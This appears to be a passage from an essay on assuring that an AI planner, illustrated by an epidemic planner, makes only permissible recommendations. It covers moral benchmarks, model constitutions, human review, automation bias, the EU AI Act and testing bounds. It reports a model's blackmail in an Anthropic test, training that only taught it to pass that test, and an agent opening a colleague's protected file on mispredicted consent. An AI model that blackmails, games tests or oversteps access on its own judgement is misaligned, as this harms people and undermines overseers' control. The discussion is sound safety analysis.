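Large language models are the most plausible substitute for experience, because they have learned from a great deal of text, including many descriptions of moral problems, and so can raise considerations that nobody programmed. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests how well they reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, at least 20 for each dilemma. A criterion might require the model to mention a particular group of people, or to explain why one concern outweighs another. A separate language model checks which criteria the reasoning meets.

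The table shows results for 14 models from 2025. The averages come from the individual models' results. The paper's text gives somewhat lower ones.

| What the criteria cover | Average share met | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 72.0% and 85.5% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% and 71.0% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% and 69.1% |
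| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1% | 27.0% and 71.1% |
| Explaining how considerations weigh against each other | 47.9% | 26.9% and 65.1% |

On average, the models missed nearly half of the considerations that the experts had listed. The experts didn't score much better. In a check on 30 dilemmas, high-quality answers that experts wrote in about 500 words averaged 0.53 out of 1. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a score of about one half is compatible with good reasoning.

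Other experts wrote high-quality answers that argued for the opposite conclusions, and these scored 0.55, not a significant difference. The developers wanted this result because they chose dilemmas with more than one defensible answer and set out to measure the reasoning alone. A model used as a planner could therefore earn a top score whichever option it recommended, and the score would not reveal whether that option was impermissible. Newer models have since replaced those in the table and may reason better, but a higher score would have the same limitation.

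### When written principles conflict

AI companies often guide their language models with long written documents. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between having a model follow clear rules and cultivating its judgement. Anthropic grants that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but warns that models can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore wants its models to apply broad principles, and reserves hard constraints for a few especially high-stakes behaviours.

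When a constitution settles the answer, a model can apply it reliably. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model shown a constitution answered 98.3% of 240 test questions correctly.

Cases where principles conflict are harder. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats telling the company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely save 50%. A model can't both do exactly what the user asks and fully protect the company from a bad decision. Twelve leading models answered the requests, and their answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

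Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three language models as judges. All five answers failed in 9.7% of the cases where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. If five very different answers all violate the specification, it may be that no answer could satisfy it. The models could instead share a weakness, but Zhang and colleagues read examples and found principles that contradicted each other.

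The judges also read the document differently, and any two of them agreed roughly 70% of the time. If one judge's objection is enough for an answer to fail, the share of high-disagreement cases in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. These rates don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to cause them.

A learned system still has to give one principle priority when two conflict. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that the training algorithm and the people who rate answers during training then make that choice, with a good deal of discretion. Suppose a city writes a document instructing its planner to respect residents' choices and to prevent serious illness. The planner could end up putting one above the other because a few raters happened to prefer certain sample answers, even though no official chose that priority.

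Even the wording of a principle can affect what a model learns. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *C3AI* that models trained on a constitution followed negatively worded principles well but struggled with positively worded ones. The two wordings can ask for nearly the same thing, such as choosing the "least unreliable" answer or the "most reliable" one.

Later models follow their documents much better. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a 2026 audit, divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable requirements and used another AI system to try to make models break them. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer Anthropic's newest model. A planner built on such a model would obey its instructions more reliably, which strengthens the first link in the guarantee, but it would still make impermissible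 recommendations wherever the document allowed them.

A low rate of violations can also mean that a model has learned to pass a particular test. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, training a model on prompts very similar to a blackmail test made it blackmail much less in that test but did not improve its results on a separate assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably improved its behaviour more widely. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in outsiders' evidence about whether models follow their specifications.

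The companies also revise the documents. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's specification as a living document that changes in response to feedback and new cases it needs to cover. People therefore still do part of the deliberation, usually after a case has exposed a gap.

### Rules as shortcuts to an agreement

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a system to decide when to stop following a rule. It starts from contractualism, the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. Working out those terms for every decision would take too long, so people rely on rules that store the results of earlier agreements. For example, a town might forbid noise after 10 pm. If every neighbour is invited to a New Year's Eve party and consents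 to the noise, the rule no longer serves its purpose and the party can go on.

Levine and colleagues suggest measuring how good an arrangement $x$ is by multiplying together what each of the $N$ people affected gains from it:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Here $\Delta u_i(x)$ is person $i$'s gain compared with not cooperating. Multiplying favours even shares. If two people gain 4 each, the product is 16, but if one gains 7 and the other 1, it is only 7, although the total gain is 8 in both cases. The system then chooses a method $m$ for reaching a decision, where $x_m$ is the arrangement that the method leads to and $C$ is the cost of using it:

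$$\max_{m}\; E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

Following a rule takes few resources, simulating a negotiation takes more computing, and bringing people together takes the most resources. A system should use a more demanding method when the better result justifies the extra resources.

They tested this idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule and simulating a negotiation gave the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule. Models told to reason from rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose between the two methods fell between the other groups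 in accuracy and length.

The test shows that instructions can change how a model reasons, and that a model can often identify cases that call for more thought. It is weak evidence that the resulting judgements are right, because Levine and colleagues wrote the answer key themselves and based it on what a negotiation would produce. Models told to imagine a negotiation were therefore using the same method that was used to write the key.

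The formula also suits bargains better than coercive public health measures. A quarantine of the poor district leaves many of its residents worse off than no agreement would, so their gains are negative and the product no longer measures mutual benefit. The city could offer enough compensation for everyone to gain, but with 100,000 residents, some would probably refuse any terms, and one person's refusal shouldn't prevent a city from containing a deadly disease. Levine and colleagues mention other contractualist standards, including terms that nobody could reasonably reject. That standard fits a quarantine better, but deciding what counts as reasonable would require further judgement.

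A more direct problem for the guarantee is that the planner can predict consent wrongly. If it may drop a prohibition whenever it predicts that the affected people would agree, the prohibition protects them only as reliably as it predicts their agreement. The colleague with the protected file never gave permission. An agent that wrongly predicts that the colleague would agree will open the file, and it may have no way to detect its mistake.

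### Agreement with people is not correctness

Learned systems do avoid one weakness of written rules, because they can respond to exceptions nobody has stated. A language model given a full account of the district quarantine may output an objection that the city chose the district because its residents are poor, even if the planner has no flag for this. If the account leaves out how the city chose the district, the model can request that information. So a learned system would plausibly judge more cases well than any list of rules a city could write.

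A learned system that is right in most cases can still recommend an impermissible intervention, and its errors are likely to be concentrated in unusual cases. Awad and colleagues warn that systems trained on examples will go wrong when an exception differs dramatically from anything in the training set.

Most studies can also measure only how often a system agrees with people, not how often it is right. In one of the kidney comparisons, 14 of the 20 participants chose the same patient. A system that sided with the majority would have matched those 14, but this does not show that the other six were wrong. If most of the city's residents live outside the poor district and approve of quarantining it, a system trained to match residents' verdicts will learn to approve too, and learning their verdicts more accurately will make it repeat their mistake more reliably. Experts are not always a better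 standard, since they differed widely over how many civilian deaths an attack could justify.

A planner can use learned judgement more safely if that judgement can only remove options. Let $L(s)$ be the options to which the learned system has no objection. The planner then recommends only from

$$\mathrm{Pass}(s) \cap L(s)$$

A learned system that can only block options, like any added rule, can't make a sound rule set unsound. It may catch a bad option that the written rules let through, though it may also block good ones. If the learned system can also restore options that the rules have blocked, as in the proposal by Levine and colleagues, the combined system is sound only if every restored option is permissible.

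### What people have to do themselves

Some of the ship's passengers may be happy to stay away from the city for ten days in return for a hotel room and compensation for lost wages. A planner can recommend that officials make this offer and report how many accept. It then doesn't need to predict anyone's consent, and the passengers can suggest terms it never considered. A simulated negotiation is more useful when the people concerned can't be asked, as with an unconscious patient. Even then, its result is a guess about what the patient would want, so doctors should defer to a patient who wakes up and disagrees.

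For larger groups, Levine and colleagues point to citizens' assemblies, which bring together a representative sample of the population to deliberate about a case and recommend a policy. An assembly could help the city set its cap on restrictions or decide whether preventing one disease is the right goal. It would have to meet before an outbreak, because it couldn't hear evidence and reach a view in the few hours before a ship docks.

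Taking part also doesn't guarantee a fair result. The poor district has 15,000 of the city's 100,000 residents, so a representative assembly of 50 would include seven or eight of them. The other members could listen to them and still vote to confine the district. Deliberation gives the district's members a chance to raise facts that the city's table leaves out, such as how many residents live in one room or would lose their jobs. A hard constraint against discriminatory measures would protect the district even if the rest of the assembly ignored those facts.

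Public justification requires officials to take part as well. A planner can give them the options it compared, its estimates and the weights it used. A language model can turn this material into a clear explanation, but it could probably write an equally fluent defence of the opposite policy. Besides publishing an explanation, officials who justify a quarantine have to answer questions from the people they confine, correct any claims that turn out to be false, and change the policy if they can't defend it.

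Delegating the choice can weaken this sense of responsibility. One participant in the kidney interviews liked the idea of doing what the computer says "and not have to feel regret or guilt about it". Relief from guilt may help someone who must make such choices every day, but an official who feels no responsibility for a decision is unlikely to defend it well.

Officials also can't defend a recommendation if they aren't allowed to say what it was based on. The public description of AllotNet labels its seven criteria A1 to A7 and withholds their names until August 2030, so that future participants don't learn what the study measures. That is sensible for an experiment, but a relief agency using the model under those terms could not tell a family which criteria had put them at the end of the queue.

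Childress and colleagues make public justification a condition of permissibility. If they are right, a planner can't ensure by itself that its recommendation will be permissible. It can recommend the quarantine on condition that officials explain and defend it to the district, and it can block any measure whose reasons they would have to keep secret. But the officials determine whether the residents get an honest explanation.

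## What assurance is possible through limits on use, testing and human review

A health agency that cannot prove that its planner's rules are sound can still make bad recommendations rarer and easier to catch. It can limit where the planner is used and what it may consider, refer some cases to people, have officials review the rest, and let residents object. It can also test the planner and calculate how often it might still fail.

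### A restricted domain of use

Manufacturers of automated cars specify an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic in which the automation can drive. Outside these conditions, a human driver is responsible. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding moral limits to the technical ones, and calls the result a moral operational design domain. It gives the example of a hammer, which someone can use to hit another person but ought to use only on nails.

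The city could let its planner choose only where and when voluntary testing sites open, and only for diseases with a reliable test and an effective treatment. If $D$ is the set of situations in this domain, the guarantee becomes:

$$R(s) \in \mathrm{Perm}(s) \quad \text{for every } s \in D$$

This is easier to satisfy because the domain excludes the ship with the untestable disease, and the planner can no longer recommend a quarantine. But the planner could still make an impermissible recommendation, for example, by putting every site in the richer districts because more people there would come.

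Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that developers must define the domain explicitly and build in a mechanism that keeps the system inside it. Engineers can already do this for physical limits. Geofencing keeps a drone within a set area, and flight envelope protection blocks pilot commands that would take an aircraft beyond its limits. Moral limits are harder to enforce. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect them to stay blurred because people disagree about morality and some of what matters can't be quantified. They therefore want people, not the AI system, to decide when to depart from these limits. That seems sensible, but it does not support a guarantee, because officials can set the limits aside under pressure.

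The planner can also leave its domain without anyone noticing. If a new virus causes the same symptoms as influenza, doctors may record the first cases as influenza, and the planner will treat the outbreak as a familiar one. Conditions that held at the start can lapse too, for example if the police gain access to the clinics' test results, so somebody has to recheck them regularly.

A different risk is that, after the planner has chosen testing sites well for two years, officials will want it to decide who must isolate. Its record with testing sites is little evidence of how well it would make that decision.

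### Prohibited actions removed before planning

Within the domain, the city can prohibit a short list $F$ of actions, so that the planner searches only $X \setminus F$. Like any hard constraint, this blocks only the listed actions, and it blocks them whatever their estimated benefits.

Removing actions before planning works better than removing them from a finished plan. Suppose a city's plan keeps measures light for two weeks because it relies on a strict quarantine in the third. If a filter removes the quarantine, the city is left with only the light measures. A planner that never had the quarantine as an option would have looked for a different plan.

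The main weakness of a list of prohibited actions is that permitted actions can add up to a prohibited one. Suppose the list prohibits quarantining a single district, but the planner can still set bus services, road closures and shop hours separately for each district. Setting all three to their strictest level in the poor district would confine its residents almost as effectively. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, because a search for low-cost plans may find this combination. If the list prohibits stay-at-home orders longer than 14 days, a planner that works week by week can still recommend consecutive one-week orders that together exceed the limit.

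The city could prohibit effects instead of named actions, for example by ruling out any plan that leaves the residents of one district unable to travel. This rule would catch the combination of closures only if the world model predicts how they affect travel.

Each prohibition added to the list makes it more likely that the planner will face a case like the ship, where its rules allowed only leaflets or doing nothing.

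### Abstention and referral

A planner can also abstain and refer the case to a person. It should do this when every option breaks a rule or when the case is unfamiliar. The first condition is easy to detect because the planner has already checked the options, but unfamiliarity is harder to detect. One method is to compare the new case with those used in training and testing, and refer it if the difference is too large. However, this detects only differences in features the planner records. If its model has no entry for medical needs, it can't distinguish a ship carrying a passenger who needs dialysis from an otherwise identical ship.

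Somebody must also decide how unfamiliar a case has to be before it goes to officials for review. Suppose that in 10,000 cases the planner would make 10 impermissible recommendations. The 500 most unfamiliar cases might include six of them, and the 2,000 most unfamiliar might include eight. Referring 2,000 cases instead of 500 would give officials a chance to catch two more, but would leave them a quarter of the time for each case, so they may miss some of the six that they would otherwise have caught.

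Referral can also depend on what is at stake. In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) want a person to intervene whenever a decision by a medical AI agent exceeds a predefined threshold, such as high risk or an irreversible outcome. In their fictional example, a 67-year-old patient with metastatic pancreatic cancer wants another aggressive treatment after two lines of treatment have failed. The agent can override the patient's wishes by recommending palliative care, or give the treatment and risk side effects that hasten the patient's death. The threshold would rightly send this case to a doctor. But many decisions on a cancer ward are high-risk or irreversible, so doctors there would have to review much of the agent's work.

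The epidemic continues while people review a referred case, so officials need a deadline for each case and an interim measure. For instance, they might ask the ship's passengers to stay on board for one night while a doctor examines them.

### Several options with their reasons

A planner that shows officials several options, with its estimates and reasons, makes them more likely to notice what it left out. If officials see the district quarantine next to testing and isolation, someone may ask why the city would confine that district. Every option shown must still pass the rules. The selection can also mislead officials. If the planner shows only home isolation, the quarantine and the stay-at-home order, they may assume that no voluntary measure would help.

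Explanations do not reliably help people recognise bad advice from an AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

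This suggests giving officials reasons they can check quickly. They could easily check "All 15,000 people confined under this plan live in the city's poorest district" against a map and income figures, but they would struggle to check "This plan offers the best balance of health and liberty."

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Officials could write down which measures they would consider and which they would rule out before they open the planner's list. This might also reveal an option the planner lacks, such as paying people to isolate.

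### How well people check AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead officials to approve a discriminatory quarantine because the planner recommended it, or to overlook a danger because the planner gave no warning. Most of the evidence on checking AI advice comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors and count how many of them doctors catch.

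*Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest experiments, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
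|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers rated most of the mammograms wrongly. The figures may not apply to ordinary practice, because the AI was simulated and nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong.

Human reviewers can still be misled by AI errors after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians,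 the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points.

Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so neither shows whether the doctors would have done better with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included a comparison with no advice. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without any.

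*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found a much smaller effect. Medical experts estimated what share of the cells in tissue images were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate. They moved their own estimate from one side of 25% to the other in only 67 of 560 assessments. Correct advice fixed a mistake in 29 of these, but wrong advice replaced a correct judgement in 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The experts had made their own estimates first, which may partly explain why they resisted wrong advice more often than the radiologists did.

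People can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it. So if a planner abstains from a case or leaves the choice to officials, the decision may not improve.

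These weaknesses also appear when advice comes from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had. If a health agency replaced its planner with a human adviser, its officials would presumably still accept some bad advice.

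Better design can help human reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The method depends on the three models detecting the error. If all three rated quarantining the poor district as acceptable, officials would see a green light next to that recommendation.

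All of these researchers tested diagnoses and estimates, not moral judgements. Officials might notice a shocking recommendation more easily than a radiologist notices a small tumour, but they might also miss subtle unfairness more often, and they would have no equivalent of a later biopsy to reveal their mistake.

### Human oversight as a legal duty

Governments often require human oversight of algorithms without evidence that it works. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two main flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it. Second, the policies rely on this oversight anyway, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. The oversight gives the public a false sense of security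 and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then have to review and approve the justification.

In *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), Green adds that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. The evidence supports his warning against treating review as sufficient, but it doesn't show that review is useless. A reviewer who catches even a third of the bad recommendations prevents a third of the harm, provided that the agency doesn't use a riskier planner because it has a reviewer.

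Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest a useful condition, that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. For example, a manager who signs off on an AI system's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates has authority but lacks the ability to use it well. An official with five minutes to decide whether to approve a quarantine has a similar problem.

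*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

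The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, policing and migration, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before these dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A planner that selects treatments could count as a medical device. It is less clear that one comparing quarantine rules belongs to any listed area.

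Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that develop a system and the organisations that use it. The developer has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the organisation decides how many cases a reviewer handles in a day. Requiring awareness may also be too little, since the physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training.

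A law can also take into account that a formal human decision may mean little. The Commission's draft guidance on employment systems considers how much influence a system actually has, so a system can count as high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision (Legal 500, *AI In HR*, 2026).

### Appeal and monitoring after the fact

Residents may notice mistakes that officials missed. Someone in home isolation could appeal because the test result in her file belongs to another patient. If the agency finds 20 similar cases, it can correct the laboratory's records. Appeals also give people the answers and corrections that public justification requires.

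Appeals come too late to prevent some harms. A 14-day quarantine may be over before anyone hears the case, and nobody can reverse a death. Some people never learn that they have grounds for appeal. If the planner closes the testing site nearest to a family and one of them falls ill, the family is unlikely to connect the illness to the planner's decision. A low place in a queue for aid can be just as hard to detect, even in a system like AllotNet, where a person must approve every outright rejection. The agency therefore has to look for harm without waiting for appeals, for example by comparing illness across districts every month.

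Monitoring takes a long time to reveal a rare failure. If a planner makes one recommendation a week and one in 1,000 is impermissible, a single city will wait about 19 years on average for the first impermissible one. A hundred cities that pool their records will wait about ten weeks, so a shared register of failures is much more useful than separate ones.

Somebody also has to act on what monitoring finds. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that the AI Act requires monitoring of systems after release but doesn't settle who is responsible when people and AI reach a decision together. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want developers and users to log every morally important decision, so that an investigator can trace a harmful outcome back to the people behind it. In the city, the log would record who set the cap on restrictions, who removed a prohibition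 and who approved the recommendation.

Long use of a planner can also weaken human review. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* warns that reviewers may gradually lose the ability to catch a system's errors, and recommends that hospitals maintain their pathologists' own diagnostic skills. A health agency could maintain its officials' planning skills by having them plan some responses without the planner.

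### Six measures for medical agents

Bisson and colleagues propose combining several of these safeguards for medical AI agents, which may have little or no human supervision when they make a decision.

| Proposed measure | What it could add | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| An ethical reasoning module that discusses decisions with the agent and keeps a record | An objection before the agent acts, and evidence for later review | The module may have the same blind spots as the agent |
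| Explicit conditions for human override | A named person decides high-risk cases | Too many cases may meet the conditions |
| Structured profiles of each patient's preferences | Less guessing about what a patient wants | A patient's wishes may change during an illness |
| Tools and training for hospital ethics committees | Informed review of the agent's decisions | The records may be too long for anyone to read |
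| A global, open collection of ethical test scenarios | Comparable tests before and after release | Developers may train their agents on the public scenarios |
| Regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of limited length in real clinics | Evidence from real use | Rare cases may not occur during the trial |

Bisson and colleagues anticipate some of these failures. They want patients to keep giving real-time feedback alongside the profiles, and they warn that records of ethical tradeoffs could become excessive. These measures are only proposals, and no trial has shown how much they reduce harm. The proposals also don't include a fixed list of treatments that an agent may never choose, which would be easy to add.

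### What testing can show

Suppose that a planner makes an impermissible recommendation in a fraction $p$ of cases. The chance that it makes none in $n$ independent test cases is $(1-p)^n$. If a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 3,000 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, or 10 bad recommendations in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the test doesn't show that. A single failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

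Lowering the bound to one in a million requires about 3 million cases without a failure. If a judge needs ten minutes for each case, reviewing 3,000 cases takes 500 hours, and reviewing 3 million takes 500,000 hours, or nearly 300 years of full-time work.

Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the use. A city that receives one recommendation a week would have at most about a 5% chance of getting a bad one within a year. A hundred such cities could together expect up to about five bad recommendations a year. That may be tolerable if the planner only chooses the opening hours of testing sites, but not if it decides whom to confine.

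The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the developers make 3,000 cases by varying each of 30 past outbreaks 100 times. If the planner gets either all the variants of an outbreak right or all of them wrong, the test provides only as much evidence as 30 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 9.5%. A test based on past outbreaks also shows little about how the planner would handle a disease that spreads in a new way.

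The agency can test unusual cases separately. If ships carrying an unknown disease make up 1% of real cases, a random test of 3,000 cases would include only about 30. A separate test of 3,000 such ships with no failures would support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate among them. Testers could invent these cases, but only if someone had already thought of this kind of situation.

The calculation also assumes that the judges recognise every impermissible recommendation. If they miss a tenth of them, the rate of detected failures is $0.9p$, so the bound on $p$ rises from 0.1% to about 0.11%. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

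These small corrections work only if the judges have some chance of noticing every kind of failure. If all the judges live outside the poor district and see nothing wrong with quarantining it, they will record no failures however often the planner recommends it. More test cases would not help, because the judges would make the same mistake in each one. The agency can estimate how much its judges miss by including recommendations it knows to be bad, but only for kinds of wrong it already recognises. Judges with different backgrounds, including some from the district, would probably help more than a larger test.

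The planner needs a new test after any substantial change. If developers correct a failure that a test revealed, passing the same 3,000 cases afterwards is weak evidence, because the correction may work only on those cases.

Human review can reduce the number of bad recommendations that take effect, though perhaps not by much. If officials missed errors as often as Dratsch's radiologists did, then of 10 bad recommendations in 10,000, about eight would get past inexperienced reviewers and five or six would get past very experienced ones.

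Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can understate how often they all fail, because they may miss the same cases. If a filter, a second model and a reviewer each miss 10% of bad recommendations independently, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the city's records don't show how it chose the district, all three may miss the same unfair quarantine. In the worst case, where they always miss the same recommendations, the combined rate is still 10%.

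### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them, and they offer a way to bring the different kinds of evidence about a planner together. For a planner that chooses voluntary testing sites, the main claim might be that no more than one recommendation in 1,000 will be impermissible. The agency would then have to support several narrower claims:

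- The planner will work only on diseases with a reliable test and treatment. The evidence is a check by a named doctor at the start of each outbreak.
- It cannot recommend a prohibited measure. The evidence is a formal proof about the software, which covers the measures as the programmers described them.
- It rarely makes other impermissible recommendations. The evidence is a clean test of 3,000 independent cases, judged by a varied group that includes residents of the poor district.
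- Officials will notice if conditions change. The evidence is a schedule of checks and a record of who carried them out.

Writing the argument down lets critics challenge each step. They could point out, for example, that the 3,000 cases all came from winter outbreaks, or that the named doctor has left. The agency can also state in advance what would invalidate the argument, such as the police gaining access to test results, and stop using the planner if that happens.

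A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of successful flying. A health agency that has already paid for a planner may also be inclined to look for reasons to approve it. An independent reviewer whose job is to find flaws would reduce this risk.

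Even a good safety case doesn't establish the guarantee, because it argues only that the system is safe enough, which allows some failures. Somebody has to decide how many failures are acceptable, and the people who bear the risk may disagree with that decision.

### The programme of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' programme of guaranteed safe AI aims for stronger assurance than testing can give. If its verifier proved that a planner meets its specification, nobody would have to judge 3 million cases to establish this. But the agency would still have to test the world model, and the same limits apply to what a clean test of that model can show.

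A proof about a model may not hold in the real world. Unlike the load on a bridge, a frightened city's reaction to a quarantine can't be measured in advance. Guarantees are harder still when the specification is moral. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention probabilistic guarantees on a system's outcomes as one way to impose moral constraints, but doubt that they would hold in real applications.

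Supporters can reply that a guarantee needs only a conservative world model, not a perfect one. An engineer unsure of a steel beam's strength can design the bridge for the lowest plausible value, and the bridge will still be safe if the beam is stronger.

The approach is still mostly a plan for research. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to fund its development. Working guarantees cover much narrower properties, such as the supply limits in the planner by Su and colleagues. Those limits are achievable because doses can be counted, and there is no comparable way to measure unfairness.

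For an epidemic planner, it is also unclear which assumptions are conservative. Suppose the city caps restrictions at 1,500 person-days per severe case averted. On the central estimate, the stay-at-home order averts 800 cases at 1,750 person-days each, which exceeds the cap. A modeller who is cautious about the disease might assume that it will cause 50% more cases and that every measure will avert 50% more. The order then averts 1,200 cases at about 1,167 person-days each, so the cap no longer rules out confining 100,000 people. If the modeller is instead cautious about restrictions and assumes that the order will avert fewer cases than expected, the planner is more likely to leave people exposed to the disease.

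The planner could require an option to pass under every plausible set of assumptions, but then it may have nothing left to recommend. If the city can't yet tell whether an epidemic is mild or severe, the stay-at-home order fails because it might be disproportionate in a mild epidemic, and voluntary testing alone fails because it might be negligent in a severe one.
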